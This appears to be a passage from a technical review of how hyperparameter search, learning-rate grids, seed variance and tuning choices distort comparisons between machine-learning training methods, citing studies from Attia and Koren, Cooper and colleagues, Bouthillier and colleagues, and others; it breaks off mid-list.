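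Each factor in the table is relative to that schedule's tuned guarantee, so the factors alone don't show which schedule is better. The tuned guarantee is 4DG/√T for linear decay and DG/√T for a fixed rate. At ρ = 10 the fixed rate still has the lower guarantee, 5.05DG/√T against 8.6DG/√T, and linear decay's becomes lower only when ρ exceeds about 23. These constants may be loose, so the theorem is better evidence about how fast each schedule deteriorates as ρ grows than about which one to use.

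Decay also can't compensate for a learning rate that starts too low, and the theorem covers only ρ of 1 or more. For all of these schedules, starting with a rate ten times too low makes the basic guarantee 5.05 times worse.

### Measuring the effect with sub-grids

Attia and Koren then trained models at learning rates spaced by a factor of about 2.15, with three runs per rate. To imitate coarser searches, they kept only every second rate, every third rate, and so on. Keeping every third rate gives one of three tenfold grids, depending on which rate comes first. To measure the average grid error directly, they took the best model from each sub-grid and averaged the results over all sub-grids with the same spacing.

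One task was logistic regression, a simple convex problem, on 100,000 synthetic examples with some labels flipped at random. The other was training a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The fixed-rate runs averaged their weights over training because their final weights alone performed worse.

| Task and measure | Grid factor | Worsening, fixed rate | Worsening, linear decay | Worsening, cosine decay |
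|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, test loss | About 100 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, test error in percentage points | About 22 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A coarse grid can therefore favour a method because its schedule tolerates a wrong learning rate. Suppose researchers compare a new optimizer with cosine decay to a baseline with a fixed rate, and the two would perform equally well with a fine search. On a grid with a factor of 22, these CIFAR-10 results imply an average false gain of about 0.31 points. That is larger than the standard deviation of about 0.2 points that Picard found between seeds on the same dataset. Giving both methods the same schedule would remove this particular advantage.

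The gap between the schedules appeared only with very coarse grids. At grid factors up to about 10, which includes most of the grids described so far, the schedules got worse by similar amounts. The risk is greater when researchers barely search, as with the largest LayerRoPE models, whose learning rates were extrapolated.

### Does the theorem apply to deep networks?

Attia and Koren's main theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, because it requires a convex loss and theirs is not convex. Sharma (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules*, notes that most guarantees for gradient-based training assume both convexity and smoothness, which typical applications lack. Attia and Koren's theorem doesn't need smoothness. Its proof ignores the early steps, which doesn't work when the loss has many valleys, because large early steps can carry the network into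 a worse valley or a better one. The theorem also covers only plain SGD, whereas many deep networks train with Adam.

Some evidence suggests that part of the theory carries over. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that schedules for training large models behave much like a bound from convex theory, closely enough that the bound helps with tuning the learning rate. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) proves that SGD with a decaying rate can find the lowest point of certain nonconvex functions in polynomial time, whereas existing analyses of fixed rates give exponential times. The proof needs an extra technical assumption and does not address whether the method tolerates a badly chosen starting rate.

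The CIFAR-10 experiment is the most direct evidence, and it supports the theory's general direction better than its exact exponents. The theory predicts that cosine decay is more tolerant than linear decay, but Attia and Koren did not observe the predicted differences between decay rates. They suggest that the differences are too small to see at moderate ρ. According to their numerical calculations, the guarantees for the decaying schedules differ by at most a factor of 2 even at ρ = 50.

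### Two searches, opposite conclusions

A well-known 2017 comparison by Wilson and colleagues found that Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. Cooper and colleagues revisited this result by training VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Heavy Ball, a version of SGD that carries over part of each step into the next. When they used a grid of learning rates spaced a factor of two apart and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, Adam again did worse.

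When they also tuned Adam's ε, all three optimizers scored about the same. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of that weight's recent gradients plus ε, a constant that prevents division by zero and is usually 0.00000001. If ε is enormous, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and behaves like Heavy Ball. A search that includes very large values of ε therefore can't leave Adam scoring much worse than Heavy Ball.

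The error bars in the first search supported the conclusion that Adam was worse. A significance test could not have revealed the problem, because it compares only the settings the researchers chose.

A second example involves only the learning rate. The same team trained an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, on a text dataset with two variants of SGD, Heavy Ball and Nesterov. Nesterov did better when the grid contained the rates 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, but Heavy Ball did better when it contained only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The second grid is the first with five points removed, so unless the reversal was due to noise, Nesterov's best rate must have been one of the removed points. Each combination of optimizer and grid had ten runs.

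### How Cooper and colleagues define deception

They call this problem hyperparameter deception. To define it, they imagine a demon, inspired by Descartes, who tries to mislead a researcher about whether method J beats method K. The demon can run searches with any grid spacing, range and seed, and can delete any results it dislikes. It can't control the random numbers that a seed produces, and it has a time budget, t. The demon represents the worst case of choices that honest researchers make by habit or accident.

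A procedure for drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could, within the budget, lead the researcher to conclude that J beats K and could also lead the researcher to conclude the opposite. They write the requirement for a safe procedure as:

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

Here p is a claim such as "J beats K", B p means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon has a strategy certain to bring something about in an expected time of at most t. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The VGG16 experiment proves that grid search with free choice of grid fails this requirement, because two reasonable searches gave opposite answers.

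The notation comes from modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary. Cooper and colleagues chose it over statistics because researchers don't draw their grids at random from any known distribution, so a different choice of grid has no defined probability.

### What their defence guarantees

In principle, a researcher could avoid deception by concluding p only if the evidence supports p and no demon could have produced evidence for the opposite within the budget. The second condition is usually impractical to check, so Cooper and colleagues also give a rule for random search, in which each run draws its settings from a chosen distribution. The researcher performs K × R runs, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it.

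For example, suppose that a group favours the wrong method by luck one time in four. Someone who repeats the search until this happens needs four groups on average. If five groups must agree, all five favour the wrong method once in 1,024 attempts, so the same person needs 5,120 groups on average, while an honest researcher needs five. The rule also makes honest researchers less likely to reach a conclusion. If each group favours the better method nine times in ten, all five agree only 59% of the time, and otherwise the researcher concludes nothing.

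Their theorem states that the rule is safe against a demon with a budget of t runs if:

R ≥ √(t × exp(γK)/K)

The constant γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. None may make any set of settings more than e^γ times as likely as another does. With K = 10 and a demon who can afford 10,000 runs, the requirement is:

| γ | Largest permitted ratio | Groups needed (R) | Total runs |
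|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 53 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 386 | 3,860 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4,694 | 46,940 |

In the first row, 530 honest runs protect against a demon that can make almost 20 times as many. In the last row, the honest search needs more runs than the demon can make, so the guarantee is useless.

The proof doesn't use convexity, so it applies to deep networks too. The limit on γ is the assumption that usually fails. If one researcher samples learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and another between 0.01 and 1, the second can draw rates that the first can't, and no finite γ covers both. The same problem arises when one search fixes Adam's ε at its default and the other tries huge values, as in the original dispute. Repeating a search in independent groups protects against luck, but if every group uses a range that misses the baseline's best rate, they can all give the same wrong answer.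 Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that their defence doesn't guarantee finding the better method.

### The defence in practice

Cooper and colleagues retested the VGG16 comparison with 200 random runs per optimizer. They replaced the unanimity rule with a looser one that the theorem doesn't cover. They drew 11 results at random, took a majority vote on which optimizer was better, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% against the claim that Heavy Ball beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject both claims, one who requires 80% would reject only the Heavy Ball claim, and one who requires 90% would conclude nothing.

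The votes seem to have compared individual runs rather than each optimizer's best run. In the published logs, the best Heavy Ball run scored 92.44% and the best Adam run 92.14%. But dozens of Heavy Ball runs scored 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, while all Adam runs scored between 91% and 92.2%. Adam therefore gained votes by rarely failing, much as a schedule that works across a wide range of learning rates benefits from a very coarse grid.

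The ranges probably contributed to this. In the logs, Heavy Ball's learning rates run from almost 0 to almost 1, and its momentum (the share of each step carried over) runs from about 0.5 to 1. For Adam, the team first ran a coarse search for good values of ε. They then kept the learning rate divided by ε, which is Adam's effective learning rate when ε is huge, between 0.5 and 0.7. Adam's search was therefore much less likely to include poor settings, so the chosen ranges may still have influenced the result.

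## Experiments that repeat the whole hyperparameter search

Cooper and colleagues showed that two reasonable searches can rank the same optimizers in opposite orders. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much results differ between ordinary searches. Measuring that requires running the whole search many times for one method on one task and comparing the best configuration from each search. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did the original study of this kind in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used about eight GPU-years to measure the variance from the search and from each random choice in training, on the same five tasks.

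| Task | Network | Hyperparameters searched | Learning rates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (classifying photographs) | VGG11 | Learning rate, weight decay, momentum, speed of learning-rate decay | 0.001 to 0.3 |
| PascalVOC (labelling each pixel of a photograph) | ResNet18, pretrained | Learning rate, momentum, weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) | BERT, a pretrained language model | Learning rate, weight decay, scale of the new initial weights | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
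| RTE (judging whether one text implies another) | BERT | Same as SST-2 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| MHC (predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system protein) | A network with one hidden layer | Size of the hidden layer, weight decay | Not searched |

### Varying one thing at a time

To study the randomness in training, the team fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs per source. The sources were the choice of training and test examples, the random distortions applied to training images, the initial weights, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the order of the data. To vary the examples, they used the bootstrap, drawing a new training set at random from the pooled data, with repeats allowed, and testing on examples not drawn.

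They fixed every seed used in training and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials each, so any difference between the 20 winning settings came from the search. They did this for random search, Bayesian optimization (which uses the results so far to pick the next setting) and a noisy grid search of their own design.

### The noisy grid

Ordinary grid search has no random element, so repeating the same grid with the same seeds 20 times would give the same answer each time. The researcher's choice of grid is arbitrary, however, and Bouthillier and colleagues simulated that choice by randomly moving the ends of the grid. They drew each new end separately from within Δ/2 of the original, where Δ is the distance between neighbouring points, and spaced the points evenly in between. On average, each point keeps its original position.

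For the grid 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, half a step on a log scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so the lower end can land anywhere from 0.00003 to 0.0003 and the upper end anywhere from 0.003 to 0.03. Halving both ends gives 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005. Doubling the lower end and halving the upper end gives 0.0002, 0.001, 0.005, a narrower grid whose neighboring values differ by a factor of 5. A researcher could have justified choosing any of these grids.

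The spread among the 20 winners therefore measures the effect of where the points fall, which the worked model calculated from a parabola. The match isn't exact, because the shifts at the two ends partly cancel in the middle of the grid, so the middle points move less than the ends. Fixing the seed also doesn't remove all the training noise, because a slightly different learning rate can change the course of a run much as a new seed would. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that rerunning a model with the same seed gave results that varied almost as much as with different seeds, just because the hardware added numbers in a different order. Some of the variance in the noisy grid is probably this kind of noise rather than grid error.

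### How large each source was

On average, the three search methods produced as much variance as weight initialization, the source researchers usually measure when they rerun a model with several seeds. A researcher who reports only the spread over seeds at one tuned setting therefore omits a source of about the same size. If the two sources were independent, the true standard deviation would be about 1.4 times the reported one. This figure is rough because 20 searches estimate a standard deviation only to within about 16%, and the sources in the study were not independent.

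Resampling the data was the largest source of variance. Weight initialization and data order each generally produced less than half as much. Most of the variance from resampling comes from the limited size of test sets. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test examples and 0.95 points on 1,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this calculation matched the spread they observed on the three classification tasks.

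This ranking of sources can be misleading, though, when we compare methods. Two methods scored on the same test set are tested on the same hard examples, so part of the data variance cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Tuning variance doesn't cancel this way when each method has its own search, unless the two have nearly the same best settings.

### Comparison with published gains

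The team then compared the total standard deviation, σ, with the improvements between successive best results on Papers with Code, a website that tracked published scores by benchmark. Some improvements were clearly larger than the noise and others were not. The average improvement was almost exactly 2σ.

Suppose two equally good methods each get one run, with the data, the seeds and the search all drawn afresh. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the new method comes out ahead by 2σ or more about 8% of the time. A team that tries a few ideas and reports the best can therefore quite easily get an average-sized published gain by luck. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because σ includes data variance, which partly cancels when both methods share a test set. The researchers then proposed a decision rule based on how often one method beats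 the other.

### Why reruns at one setting are correlated

In the worked model, running more seeds at one tuned setting reduced the seed noise but not the grid error. The scores from such reruns are correlated because they all use the setting that a single search happened to select.

To see what this does to the average, write each score as the sum of three parts: the method's average performance over all possible searches, the effect of the setting that this particular search chose, and the effect of the seed. Let V be the variance of a single score, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores that share a setting. The setting's effect then has variance ρV and the seed's effect has variance (1 − ρ)V. Averaging k runs then gives:

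variance of the average = ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k

Bouthillier and colleagues write the same formula as:

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV

With V = 1, ρ = 0.3 and k = 100, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.297, so the variance is 0.307. The average of three scores from independent searches has a variance of 1/3, or about 0.333. Averaging 100 seeds at one tuned setting therefore reduces the variance only slightly more than averaging three full repeats of the search.

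The next table gives the number of full repeats that a set of seeds is worth, which is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 100 seeds | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the worked model's example, the correlation was about 0.02 with a twofold grid and 0.73 with a tenfold one, close to the top and bottom rows of the table. This is why ten seeds helped so much with the twofold grid and so little with the tenfold one.

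### The ideal and biased estimators

Bouthillier and colleagues call the average of k scores the ideal estimator when each score comes from a new hyperparameter search with new seeds and a new split of the data. Their biased estimator takes less compute because it searches once and then reruns the best setting k times. It is biased because that setting may suit the seeds and data used in the search better than it suits others.

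With k = 100, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours to compute and the biased one took 21. Most of the difference comes from the number of training runs. If each search has 200 trials, the ideal estimator needs about 20,000 runs and the biased one about 300.

They computed the biased estimator in three ways, and compared its precision with that of the ideal one:

| What changes between the 100 reruns | Worth this many full repeats |
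|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The first row shows the usual practice in deep learning. Even on the task where it did best (RTE), 100 reruns were only as informative as two full repeats. Reusing one hyperparameter search only partly explains this, because the reruns also share one split of the data.

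Adding more sources of randomness makes the average more precise. The reruns vary more relative to one another, but they have less in common, so ρ falls and averaging works better. The bias was about the same in all three versions, so the improvement came from the lower correlation. Changing more seeds between runs requires no extra training.

The figure of 100 comes from the MHC task, the only one where the estimator that uses less compute matched the ideal one. The researchers suspect this is because the hyperparameter search produced relatively little variance there. MHC is also the only task where the search did not include the learning rate.

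Repeating a search takes so much compute here because each search has 200 trials, but repeating a three-point sweep takes only three more runs. Suppose ρ is 0.7 and a researcher has enough compute for 12 runs. One sweep followed by nine reruns of the winner gives an average with a variance of 0.73. Three sweeps on shifted grids, each followed by one fresh run, give a variance of 0.33. Using the nine search runs for one finer grid may be better still, because that reduces the grid error itself, whereas repeating the coarse sweep only averages it.

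### What the measurements leave out

The result can't simply be carried over to short learning-rate sweeps, and several features of the design push in different directions.

- **Search length.** In most cases, the spread between searches stopped shrinking before 50 trials, so the researchers thought that larger budgets would not reduce it in similar search spaces. A three-point sweep ends long before that, and its spread is probably larger.
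- **Several hyperparameters at once.** With four hyperparameters, as on CIFAR-10, a full grid of 200 runs has room for only three values of each, since four values would need 256 runs. Three learning rates between 0.001 and 0.3 are a factor of 17 apart, which is coarser than most published grids. But raising the momentum also makes the effective step larger, so nine combinations of the two can partly fill the gaps.
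- **Good ranges.** The team deliberately chose ranges that contained the best values known from the original studies. This mostly excludes edge optima, which can cause the largest grid errors.
- **Small, old models.** VGG11 and ResNet18 were already modest by 2021, and the BERT runs began from one pretrained model, so they say nothing about variation in pretraining.

Later sweeps do not compare the best settings from repeated searches. For example, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found more variation across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of cases, but it measured variation over all the settings tried, good and bad.

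### Short searches

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom came close to the same design before Bouthillier and colleagues did. They tuned language models with an automatic search of about 1,500 trials, then retrained the best settings with new seeds. The original validation scores of these settings were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. Picking the best of four equally good runs would give roughly the same advantage by luck, which is surprisingly little for 1,500 trials. But they ran each search only once, so they could not tell whether another search would have found a better setting.

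Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, retuned four kinds of model for each of 100 pairs of seeds, using a 500-trial random search. The neural network's search included only three learning rates (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001). They saw no substantial difference in variation between retuned and fixed hyperparameters, but their figures are less clear. When they varied the training seed, retuning widened the interquartile range of the scores for all four kinds of model, from 0.0014 to 0.0018 for the neural network and from 0.0011 to 0.0022 for gradient boosting. When they varied the data split, retuning narrowed the range for all four. The study used one small dataset of simulated telescope readings, and the researchers described their study as limited.

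The evidence on very short searches comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports searches equivalent to only ten full training runs each, repeated five times. Random search over the learning rate alone gave a mean score (lower is better) of 78 with a standard deviation of 5 on one simple control task, and 89 with a standard deviation of 25 on another. Searching over three hyperparameters on the second task with the same amount of training gave a mean of 401 with a standard deviation of 363, because some searches never found a good setting.

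The same experiments produced a clear false gain. On the first task, with all hyperparameters in the search and one seed per setting, DEHB, a more sophisticated search method, found settings that scored 70.6 on average, against 77.8 for random search (lower is better). On ten fresh seeds, the DEHB settings scored 341 and the random-search settings 137. DEHB had found settings that happened to work with the seeds used in the search. Reinforcement learning is noisier than most supervised training, so we shouldn't expect reversals this large elsewhere.

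### Larger models

AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm reaches a target score, comes closest to repeating this design on larger models. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) proposed five independent tuning studies of 20 trials each for every algorithm and task, to imitate five practitioners tuning the same method separately. An algorithm's result is the median of the five studies.

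Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran the first competition, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, and cut the number of trials per study to five. The tasks included image classification on ImageNet, translation and speech recognition. Even with only five trials per study, scoring one algorithm took an average of 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, three entries reached the target in at least one study but not in the three out of five that the rules required. One was Distributed Shampoo, which ranked first among the entries that tuned their hyperparameters in this way. With a single study, each of these entries could have passed or failed by luck.

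These results don't separate tuning variance from seed variance. Distributed Shampoo came with a fixed list of five settings, so its studies differed only in their seeds, while other entries drew their settings from a search space. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that three studies would be enough, which would save 40% of the compute. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which added a language model. The paper concentrates on a track where each entry uses one fixed configuration for every task, so there is no search to repeat.

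Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) revisited correlated reruns in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, using language models with up to 0.6 billion parameters. They found that averaging results over 20 random splits of the data could help as much as making the test set about 11 times larger. Retraining on one fixed split helps less because every run uses the same test examples. They kept the hyperparameters fixed in the language experiments, so those results include no variance from tuning.

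There appears to be no equivalent of the 20 repeated searches for language models trained from scratch. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) comes closest. It trained a 350-million-parameter model at three learning rates with each of three seeds. Fitting a parabola to each seed's results gave best learning rates that varied by only 2.6%. With the illustrative curvature, a miss of that size raises the loss by about 0.00001 nats, which is negligible. But every seed used the same three learning rates, so the experiment shows how much the seed moves the estimated optimum, not how much a different grid would.

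For larger models, even repeating runs with different seeds often takes too much compute. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compares three optimizers on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and its compute budget did not allow repeated runs or confidence intervals.

The sub-grid method that Attia and Koren used on CIFAR-10 would measure the effect of grid placement at this scale with less compute. Nine learning rates spaced by a factor of 2 contain three different three-point sweeps, each with a grid factor of 8, so nine runs per method would give the results of all three sweeps. Three sweeps are too few to estimate a variance well, but they would show whether the ranking of two methods depends on where the grid starts.

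## Large sweeps that vary settings and seeds together

Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating a hyperparameter search produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. Several larger studies from 2026 vary settings and seeds in the same experiment, so they can compare the two sources of variance directly. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because some studies compared a wider range of settings than others. The choice of settings mattered far more than the seed in a study of control programs, while seed noise in a study of image generators was large enough to hide the difference between neighbouring learning rates.

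### Control policies on 114 datasets

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* studies offline policy learning, in which a program, called a policy once trained, learns to control something, such as a simulated robot, from a fixed set of recordings without practising. The team trained 162,864 policies with ten learning algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly one million GPU hours. Half of the datasets involve continuous controls, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and the other half come from Atari games, where the player chooses between a few buttons.

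For almost every pair of algorithm and dataset, the team tried about 200 combinations of hyperparameters. Most of the learning rates came from the range 0.00001 to 0.01. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches the policy that made the recordings, though scores can exceed 1. To measure seed variation, the team trained the setting at the 95th percentile of each search with five seeds.

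Scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of the 731 pairs the team compared, or 83% after it removed outlying settings. These percentages show how often settings had the larger effect, but not how much larger it was. The comparison is also slightly biased towards settings. Most algorithms have 11,400 continuous-control policies, or 200 for each of 57 datasets, so each setting seems to have had only one run. The spread across settings would then include seed noise. Even if the hyperparameters had no effect, settings would show the larger spread in somewhat more than half of the pairs. The observed 92% is far higher, so the settings clearly matter.

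Among the best 25% of settings in each search, however, results varied only about as much across settings as across seeds. The team therefore ranked the algorithms by averaging the best quarter of each search, without any reruns, and compared this ranking with one from the five-seed runs. The two rankings put about 3% or 8% of algorithm pairs in opposite orders, depending on the measure.

On the Atari datasets, the learning rate had the strongest association with the score for every algorithm. In continuous control, other hyperparameters, such as the size of the hidden layers or the weight given to future rewards, had a stronger association for at least five of the ten algorithms. A sweep over the learning rate alone would therefore miss much of the variation across settings that the 92% figure measures.

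The ranges seem to have been wide enough for most algorithms. The team compared the best 10% of trials with all trials, looking at the share that had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of an end of its range. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, although it reached 4.8 for the algorithm CQL. The check pools all hyperparameters, so it could miss one whose best value lay outside its range.

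### How tuning changed the ranking

The team also ran five of the algorithms from their original code, using three seeds each and the settings that their inventors recommended or had used on the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs covered, the tuned models generally scored much better, and tuning moved the algorithm IQL ahead of BCQ. A comparison using published settings would have favored BCQ, and running three seeds would not have revealed the mistake. Some of the change may come from the code rather than the tuning, because the tuned runs used a different implementation.

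Tuning also improved simple baselines. Behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the recordings, often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons. After tuning, it ranked closer to the middle in continuous control, and a version that first filters the recordings came top on Atari.

Default settings can lower scores even more. On 25 datasets, six algorithms had an average score of 0.47 with a popular software library's defaults and 0.93 with full tuning (both averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the scores). When a new method beats a baseline run at its defaults, the whole gain may therefore come from not tuning the baseline.

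In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, likely because the good algorithms scored so close together. On the 28 datasets of simulated robot movement, seven of the ten algorithms averaged between 1.017 and 1.035, so a small late improvement in one of them can change the order. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while the scores kept rising. BCQ averaged only 0.05 there and the other four algorithms at least 0.84, so part of the order was clear from the start.

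The choice of datasets can also change the winner. When the team drew 12 of the 57 continuous-control datasets at random, the top algorithm differed from the full set's winner in 24% of the draws. A paper that tests on a dozen datasets therefore has uncertainty from dataset choice as well as from tuning and seeds.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a program learns from recordings to reach chosen goals. On four groups of tasks, it reports seed variances between 0.0025 and 0.0043, averaged over four algorithms, and reasonably calls them small next to the differences across settings. But a variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points of success rate, which is easily enough to reverse the order of two good methods with one run each.

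### Image generators with many seeds

Researchers usually judge image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts a large set of generated images and a set of real images to lists of numbers, and FID measures how much the statistics of the two sets differ, so lower is better. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred SiT generators on ImageNet to find out how much the score depends on luck.

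They first trained 25 models with the same recipe and different seeds, and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation between models was 0.44, about 3.2 times the 0.14 between sets of images from one model. Papers that give an error bar for FID usually get it by generating more images from a single model, so the error bar leaves out the larger variation between models.

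Training this kind of generator adds fresh noise to the images at each step, which is an extra source of randomness. The standard deviation of FID was 0.34 when only this noise varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. With all three fixed, rounding differences in the hardware still changed the weights by about 5–6% across 24 training runs, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had found much larger differences between language models trained with the same seed, so the effect of rounding depends on the task.

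Dufour and colleagues then trained 19 to 25 models at each of four sizes for up to two million steps. The coefficient of variation between seeds stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% at every size and checkpoint from 200,000 steps on, with a median of 1.3%. Larger models did not have less variation. At the end of training, the coefficient was 0.7% for the smallest size and 1.4% for the largest.

A 1.3% variation gives one trained model with an FID of 15 a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.38, which is wider than the gaps of 0.1 that the researchers say routinely separate published methods. A lucky seed can also make training look faster. At the largest size, the luckiest seed reached the unluckiest seed's final score in about half the steps.

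### Ten learning rates with ten seeds each

For the learning-rate experiment, Dufour and colleagues trained each of the four sizes at ten rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005. Each rate was 1.29 times the one before, a much finer grid than in most papers. They used ten seeds for each combination of size and rate, about 400 networks in all, and stopped training at 100,000 steps.

They scored every network with and without guidance, a technique that pushes each generated image more strongly towards the requested class. They tuned the guidance strength separately for every run. Guidance usually improves the images a great deal, so the guided score is closer to what users of the model would see.

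| Model size | Best rate, guided FID | Seed variation at that rate | Best rate, unguided FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (smallest) | 0.0003 | 1.7% | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.00023 | 1.9% | 0.0005 |
| L | 0.0003 | 2.0% | 0.0005 |
| XL (largest) | 0.0003 | 2.3% | 0.0005 |

With guidance, the curve of FID against learning rate had a flat bottom at each size. The average FID at the rates on either side of the best one fell within the range that different seeds produced at the best rate. The researchers therefore treat three neighbouring rates as equally good. The highest of the three is about 1.7 times the lowest, since they span two grid steps of 1.29 times each.

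Whether the three rates look equal depends on how many seeds we use. The researchers also resampled the ten seeds many times and recorded which rate had the best average. For three of the four sizes, a single rate won in 83–97% of the resamples, so ten seeds were usually enough to pick one rate out of the window. One seed usually would not be, because its score could fall anywhere in the overlapping ranges. At the largest size, even ten seeds left three candidates, which won 51%, 28% and 21% of the resamples.

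Seed variation was lowest at learning rates one to three grid steps below the best one, where the networks had not yet moved far from their initial weights. A seed study run at too low a learning rate would therefore underestimate the noise at the best rate.

### An optimum at the edge of stability

At all four sizes, the average FID without guidance kept improving as the learning rate rose to 0.0005, the highest in the grid. At this rate, three of the ten seeds diverged at the smallest size and one at the largest. Someone who ran one seed per rate and scored without guidance would probably have picked 0.0005 and seen no sign in the score that the choice was risky.

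At sizes B and L, the guided FID at a learning rate of 0.0005 was 7.7–11.5% worse than at the best rate, and the range between seeds was 5 to 12 times as wide. One seed at size B had an FID of 31.3, while the others were around 17.

This is an edge optimum, but extending the grid, the usual remedy, would have helped little because training was already starting to fail. Choosing the learning rate with the same score that the paper will report would have helped more. Individual seeds showed the same problem. The guided and unguided scores picked different learning rates for 8 of 10 seeds at size S, 6 of 8 at size B and 5 of 10 at size L. Both scores were computed on the same trained networks, so the disagreement came from the scoring.

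### Separating the schedule's shape from its base rate

A learning-rate schedule has a base rate, usually the highest rate it reaches, and a shape, which sets the fraction of the base rate used at each step. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, searched for the best shapes. They tuned the base rate separately for every shape because its effect would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

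The study compared eight families of learning-rate schedule shapes on three small tasks: linear regression, a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 8 million weights. On CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 3,600 shapes per family and trained each at 16 base rates with ten seeds, or 576,000 runs per family. The paper gives the range of base rates as 0.0001 to 0.1 in one place and 0.001 to 0.1 in another, so neighboring rates differed by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.4. The researchers then retrained the best 100 schedules with 100 seeds each.

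The base learning rate mattered far more than the schedule family, except that schedules with a warmup and no decay did worse on all three tasks. The other families differed less, but the differences were real on CIFAR-10, where the best flexible families reached a training error of about 6.4% and the standard cosine shape reached 9.2%. Schedules without decay had much lower best base rates than most of the others, so comparing all families at one shared rate would have exaggerated their disadvantage. The researchers recommend retuning the base rate for every new family, because a good schedule may otherwise look bad.

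Their linear regression task is especially useful because they could calculate the best possible schedule, so the search's errors are directly visible. They tested 3,600 schedule shapes with 100 seeds each, and the best ones appeared to beat the theoretical optimum. When they reran those shapes with 1,000 seeds, the calculated schedule was better than all of them.

Selection bias is the likely cause. If 3,600 schedules were equally good, the best average would beat the typical one by about 3.6 standard errors through luck alone. The researchers suspect the skewed loss distribution also contributed. An average over 100 runs can easily include too few of the rare, very bad runs and so come out too low.

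The same task shows how a poor search can hide a good method. One very flexible family, with seven adjustable parameters, had a loss 0.000085 above the optimum in the random search. When the researchers fitted the family to the known best schedule, they found a member only 0.00002 above the optimum. About three quarters of the family's original gap therefore came from the search. On CIFAR-10, where the best schedule was unknown, this family still did not catch up with the others when the search covered ten times as many shapes.

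### How often a few seeds miss a good schedule

The researchers had to decide how many seeds to use in the first stage of the search. If they used too few, a good schedule could have bad luck and never reach the final stage. This is a false negative, and they measured how often it happened for one family of shapes on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained each schedule with two separate sets of 100 seeds.
2. They ranked the schedules by the median training error over the first set, and took the best 100 as the reference.
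3. They ranked them again with 1, 3, 10 or all 100 seeds from the second set, and took the best 100 of each ranking.
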